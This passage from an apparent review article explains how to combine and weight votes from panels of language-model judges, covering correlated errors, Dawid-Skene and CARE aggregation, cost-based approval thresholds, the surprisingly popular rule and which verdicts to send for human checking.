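The plus sign before the last term is correct, though it looks wrong. Without that term, the formula subtracts too much for agreement. For example, if a panel consists of one model that is right 83 per cent of the time, an exact copy of it contributes 0.34 − 1 + 0.66 = 0, on a scale where a yes-or-no answer holds at most 1 bit of information. A judge who tosses a coin also contributes 0. Without the last term, the copy would score −0.66 and the coin-tosser would seem the better choice.

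Turkmen and colleagues tested 12 models on 8,366 yes-or-no medical questions. Their procedure selected two OpenAI models first and then Qwen3-235B, which was right 77.4 per cent of the time, even though other OpenAI models were more accurate. The five-model panel it selected had an error of 16.3 per cent, compared with 17.0 per cent for the five most accurate models. Without its last term, the formula selected an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with 66 per cent accuracy as the second member, and the panel's error levelled off at about 17.3 per cent.

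These gains are small. In one run, the best model alone had an error of 16.9 per cent. The five most accurate models together did no better, and the carefully chosen five improved on it by about half a percentage point. Larger panels did worse, partly because of how Turkmen and colleagues combined the votes. For each pattern of votes, they looked up which answer had usually been right before. Twelve models can produce 4,096 patterns, and there were only about 6,700 questions to learn from. They also prove that choosing the most accurate models would be best if errors were independent.

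### Answers rescued and answers spoiled

Ali (2026), in *Quantifying Diversity of Thought*, studies the smallest panel, a strong model and a weaker one. Pooling their votes can gain a question that only the weaker model gets right, or lose one that only the stronger model gets right. There are always more questions of the second kind. If the stronger model is right on 70 questions and the weaker on 66, and the stronger is wrong on 10 of those 66, then both are right on 56 and only the stronger is right on the other 14. Pooling therefore helps only if it gains a larger share of the first kind than it loses of the second.

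Ali had ten openly available models answer every question 24 times and gave the weaker model of each pair 40 per cent of the vote. On 3,000 graduate-level questions, pooling rescued on average 33.8 per cent of the answers it could rescue and spoiled 16.5 per cent of those it could spoil. Ignoring small effects on the other questions, the gain is

0.338 × r − 0.165 × (r + gap),

where r is the number of questions that only the weaker model gets right and the gap is the difference in accuracy. In the example, this gives 3.4 − 2.3, or about one more correct answer in 100. If the weaker model were alone in being right on only three questions, pooling would do slight harm. At these rates, the weaker model helps if r is roughly as large as the gap or larger.

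Most pairs failed that test. Pooling helped 20 of the 45 pairs on the graduate-level questions, 11 on a smaller set of science questions and 7 on tasks in digital forensics, where the models differed widely in accuracy. On the forensic tasks, 35 pairs did no better than their stronger model at any weight Ali tried.

The ordinary error correlation explained at most 9 per cent of the variation in these gains. Two models with very different accuracies can't have highly correlated errors, so the correlation can be low simply because one of them is weak. Someone who picks the pair with the lowest correlation may be picking a pair that includes a weak model.

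### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In forecasting, a plain average often beats one with carefully estimated weights, even though the plain average counts good and mediocre judges equally. Economists call this the forecast combination puzzle. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) credits Smith and Wallis with an explanation: if the best weights are close to equal, estimating them can add more error than the weighting removes.

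Suppose two unbiased judges have independent errors with typical sizes of 10 and 11. Their plain average has a typical error of 7.43. The best weights, 55 per cent for the better judge and 45 per cent for the other, reduce it by only 0.03, to 7.40. But nobody knows the typical errors exactly. If they are estimated from 20 past questions, an ordinary estimation error would give the better judge a weight of about 44 or 65 per cent, depending on its direction. Either weight produces a typical error of nearly 7.6, about 0.15 worse than the plain average.

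*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research, reports that the possible gain from unequal weights is often too small to make up for the error in estimating them. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) says that estimated weights can be further from the best weights than equal weights are, and that a judge's record may stop being a good guide when conditions change. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) reports that the usual tests of forecast accuracy generally can't distinguish estimated weights from equal ones, so even a real improvement can be hard to confirm.

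None of this justifies equal weights for judges of very different ability. A long record can justify weighting some judges much more than others. Averaging only the top few judges, as with select crowds, requires less data than estimating a precise weight for each judge.

### Inferring reliability without an answer key

Often the judges have no track record because nobody has marked their past answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate reliability from the votes alone. It starts with provisional answers, such as the majority's. It uses those answers to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake, then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the more reliable judges. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing.

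On yes-or-no questions, a judge who is right with probability p, whether the true answer is yes or no, gets a weight of ln[p / (1 − p)]. A judge who is right 90 per cent of the time gets 2.20 and one who is right 70 per cent gets 0.85, so the more accurate judge outvotes two of the less accurate ones. These weights are best if the judges' errors are independent and the accuracy estimates are correct.

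Judges who share errors can make the method fail, because it treats their agreement as proof of skill. Suppose three of five judges are copies, right 70 per cent of the time, and the other two are independent and right 80 per cent of the time. The copies always form a majority, so their answers become the provisional answers, and they appear to be right every time. The two better judges agree with them on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of questions, so they appear to be right only 62 per cent of the time. Repeating the steps changes nothing. The method ends up giving every answer a probability close to 1, but only 70 per cent of its answers are right, fewer than either of the better judges would have got right alone.

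A rule that uses each judge's true accuracy can still fail if it wrongly assumes that the judges' errors are independent. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) gives an example with three judges in which such a rule picks the wrong answer with near certainty because it counts the same evidence more than once.

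Kohli tried several weighting methods on the stored votes of nine language models. For the accuracy-weighted vote, Kohli used the correct answers on other items to set the weights.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid-Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy-weighted vote | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |

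Dawid-Skene on AlphaNLI gave the best result of the first two methods, closing about 11 per cent of the gap between the accuracy of the majority vote and the accuracy predicted for independent judges. A third method, which used the correlations between judges, closed 21 per cent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than the majority vote on AlphaNLI.

Weighting the votes by accuracy was unlikely to make much difference. On MNLI the judges were right between 64 and 72 per cent of the time, so with weights proportional to accuracy, four judges can never outvote five, and the weights do little except break ties.

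Kohli's claim that no weighting scheme can make up for the missing independence is too strong if the aim is simply better answers. Giving all the weight to one judge is also a weighting scheme, and on SNLI, giving it all to Claude Sonnet 4.5 would have closed almost half the gap. Discovering this would take marked questions, but a few hundred would probably be enough to detect a six-point lead over the panel.

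### Modelling what the judges share

A more ambitious approach estimates the shared errors and removes them. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume that each judge's score reflects the true quality of an answer plus other things that sway several judges at once, such as its length. Their method uses how the scores rise and fall together to separate a few influences that many judges share from links between particular judges. It treats the strongest shared influence as quality and weights the judges accordingly, without an answer key.

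The tests of CARE used 12 public datasets, with 11 to 20 small models as judges. The headline error reduction of up to 26.8 per cent comes from comparing CARE with the majority's score on one dataset. On that dataset, a plain average of the scores was already much better than the majority's score, and CARE improved on the average by only 9 per cent. Across all six datasets with numerical scores, CARE improved on the average by 17 per cent.

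One version of CARE beat the majority vote on all six datasets that offered two options. The other version was less accurate than the majority vote on three of them, so a user would have to know which version to pick. Dawid-Skene was even less predictable. It raised accuracy from 60 to about 70 per cent on one dataset and lowered it from 70 to 55 per cent on another.

The method's weak point is its assumption that quality is the strongest thing the judges have in common. If they all favour long answers more than good ones, the method will treat length as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of answers that people have rated, which seems wise in any case because the scores alone can't reveal an error that every judge shares.

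Balasubramanian and colleagues work out when a weighted vote is the right kind of rule. In their model, it is if the judges influence or resemble one another equally strongly whichever answer is correct, although the weights have to account for the dependence. If the judges agree more when one of the answers is true, their level of agreement is also evidence, which no weighted vote can use. In an extreme example, each judge votes yes half the time whatever the truth, but the judges nearly all vote the same way when the answer is yes and split when it is no. A single vote then carries no information, but in a large panel an even split shows that the answer is no, and near-unanimity shows that it is yes, even if nearly all the votes are no.

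### How many votes a decision needs

A majority is a sensible threshold when both kinds of mistake are equally serious, but often one is worse. Approving a faulty program, for example, may do much more harm than sending a good one back. In the table, five judges each approve 80 per cent of good proposals and 25 per cent of bad ones. Rejecting a good proposal carries a penalty of 1 and accepting a bad one a penalty of 4, and the panel judges 100 of each. The last three columns assume a latent correlation of 0.5 for both good and bad proposals.

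| Approvals needed | Good rejected, independent | Bad accepted, independent | Cost | Good rejected, correlated | Bad accepted, correlated | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.8 | 10.4 | 47 | 14.7 | 20.0 | 95 |
| 4 | 26.3 | 1.6 | 33 | 27.1 | 10.3 | 68 |
| 5 | 67.2 | 0.1 | 68 | 48.8 | 3.8 | 64 |

It is best to require four of the five approvals when the judges' errors are independent, and all five when they are correlated. Correlated errors make it much more likely that four judges will approve the same bad proposal, and they also mean that requiring a fifth approval rejects fewer good ones.

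Li and Hai measured how much such choices help, using 174,384 votes by 28 language models. The models checked factual claims, solutions to mathematics problems, computer programs and answers to questions that invite misconceptions. Li and Hai set the thresholds on half the items and tested them on the rest, for five ratios of severity between the two errors.

Majority voting had a loss of 60.25 on the study's scale. Choosing the threshold by the severity of each type of error, while still assuming independence, reduced this to 52.50. Allowing for correlation as well reduced it to 50.77. About four fifths of the improvement therefore came from considering which error is worse, which requires no model of dependence. Allowing for correlation changed the chosen threshold in 41 per cent of cases but reduced the loss by only 1.73 points (95 per cent confidence interval: 0.68 to 2.33), because switching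 between thresholds with similar losses makes little difference.

### When only a minority knows

Weights and thresholds based on past accuracy don't help with a misleading question that most of the usually reliable judges get wrong. In 2017 Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed a rule that sometimes does. Each judge gives an answer and predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The panel then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that more judges gave than the panel had predicted.

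Their best-known example is the question whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes because it is a large and famous city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Suppose 65 per cent say yes, and 90 per cent would have said yes if Philadelphia were the capital. Suppose also that everyone knows both figures but not which case holds, and that before consulting their own knowledge they would put the chance that the correct answer is yes at 60 per cent.

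Someone who leans towards yes then puts the chance at 67.5 per cent and predicts that 0.675 × 90 + 0.325 × 65 = 82 per cent will say yes. Someone who leans towards no puts the chance at 30 per cent and predicts 72.5 per cent. The average prediction is that 79 per cent will say yes, but only 65 per cent do. "No" is more popular than predicted, so the rule picks it, although only 35 per cent chose it.

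The rule works here because every prediction falls between the actual split and the split that would occur if the wrong answer were true. The right answer gets more votes in the actual split, so people on average predict too few votes for it. This requires people to answer honestly, to reason well from what they know, and to agree on how the votes would split in either case. If they underestimated how common the misconception is and predicted 60 per cent for yes, the rule would pick the wrong answer.

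The rule also requires that some panel members know the right answer. If every member gets a question wrong, the right answer gets no votes and can't be more popular than predicted. The rule would therefore also fail on the 17 mathematics problems that none of Chen's 67 models solved.

### Splits and unanimous verdicts

Disagreement is a useful warning because on a yes-or-no question at least one judge must be wrong. In Kohli's test on MNLI, the majority was right on 63.1 per cent of the 681 items that divided the judges and 90.9 per cent of the unanimous ones. Sending every split verdict to a person would have covered about 90 per cent of the panel's mistakes, all but the 29 unanimous ones, but the person would have had to review two thirds of the items.

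A unanimous verdict can be less reliable than a divided one. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) analyses a simple model of nine judges. Each judge is wrong 20 per cent of the time, except in one case in ten, when something such as a false document misleads them all and each is wrong 80 or 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how often the majority is wrong for each split of the votes.

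| Split | Majority wrong if 80% are misled | Majority wrong if 90% are misled |
|---|---|---|
| 5–4 | 26.0% | 20.8% |
| 6–3 | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| 7–2 | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| 8–1 | 10.0% | 12.5% |
| 9–0 | 10.0% | 24.3% |

The last figure is easy to check. In an ordinary case, all nine judges are right with probability 0.8⁹ = 0.134. In a misleading case, all nine are wrong with probability 0.9⁹ = 0.387. Misleading cases are a ninth as common as ordinary ones, but each is almost three times as likely to produce unanimity, so they account for about a quarter of unanimous verdicts. Li and Hai describe a similar effect in panels that approve proposals, where unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality if errors are more correlated on bad proposals than on good ones.

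This affects which cases to check when money is limited. Suppose there is enough money to check about a quarter of the cases, and a second check is wrong 2 per cent of the time. If 80 per cent of judges get the misleading cases wrong, checking the cases with the closest votes reduces the panel's error from 11.6 to 7.9 per cent, while checking at random reduces it to 9.1 per cent. If 90 per cent of judges get them wrong, checking the closest votes leaves an error of 10.0 per cent, which is worse than checking at random (9.4 per cent), while starting with the unanimous verdicts leaves 6.7 per cent.

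This result is calculated, not measured. Kohli's panel looks more like the first case, since its split verdicts were much less reliable than its unanimous ones. An organisation can find out which case applies by having someone check a random sample of verdicts at each level of agreement, including unanimous ones. If it checks only disagreements, it will miss the mistakes that all its judges share.

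The checker must also err on different cases from the judges. In Krishnamaneni's model, if the checker is always wrong in the misleading cases that fool 80 per cent of judges, checking every verdict leaves an error of 11.8 per cent, slightly more than with no checks.

### Where different errors come from

Choosing and weighting judges can use only the differences that a panel already has. Changing the prompt is the easiest way to look for more differences, but rewording it barely affected the correlations in Kohli's test. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.5 helped no more than rewording did and left the effective number of judges at 2.17. Li and Hai found that a typical model makes nearly the same mistakes each time, so asking one model several times adds even less.

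The evidence on using another company's model is mixed. In Turkmen and colleagues' medical test, the latent correlation was 0.7 to 0.8 between models of the same family and 0.4 to 0.5 between models of different families. But Kohli found only a slight difference, and Li and Hai found no clear link between model family and shared errors on bad cases after allowing for the models' ability and the task. Another company's model is worth trying, but its errors on marked questions are a much better guide than which company made it.

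Giving each model separate evidence should help more, for the same reason that a second laboratory test helps a jury. The studies by Kohli, by Li and Hai, and by Turkmen and colleagues all gave every model the same material, so they can't show how much more separate evidence helps. Even if two models search for documents separately, they may find the same false page.

A different kind of check, such as running code instead of reading it, avoids some shared mistakes. In Li and Hai's programming task, 157 of the 357 programs contained a planted fault that made them fail an official test. Running those tests would have caught all 157, including any that the models missed when they read the code. But ordinary programs don't come with tests known to catch their faults, and a model that writes its own tests may build the same misconception into them.

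Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o write 30 small programs that score answers on features such as structure, readability and factuality. When they added eight of these to the language models on their panels, CARE's error was 15 per cent lower than the majority vote's. This figure compares two ways of combining the scores, so it doesn't show how much the programs contributed or how far their errors differed from the models'.
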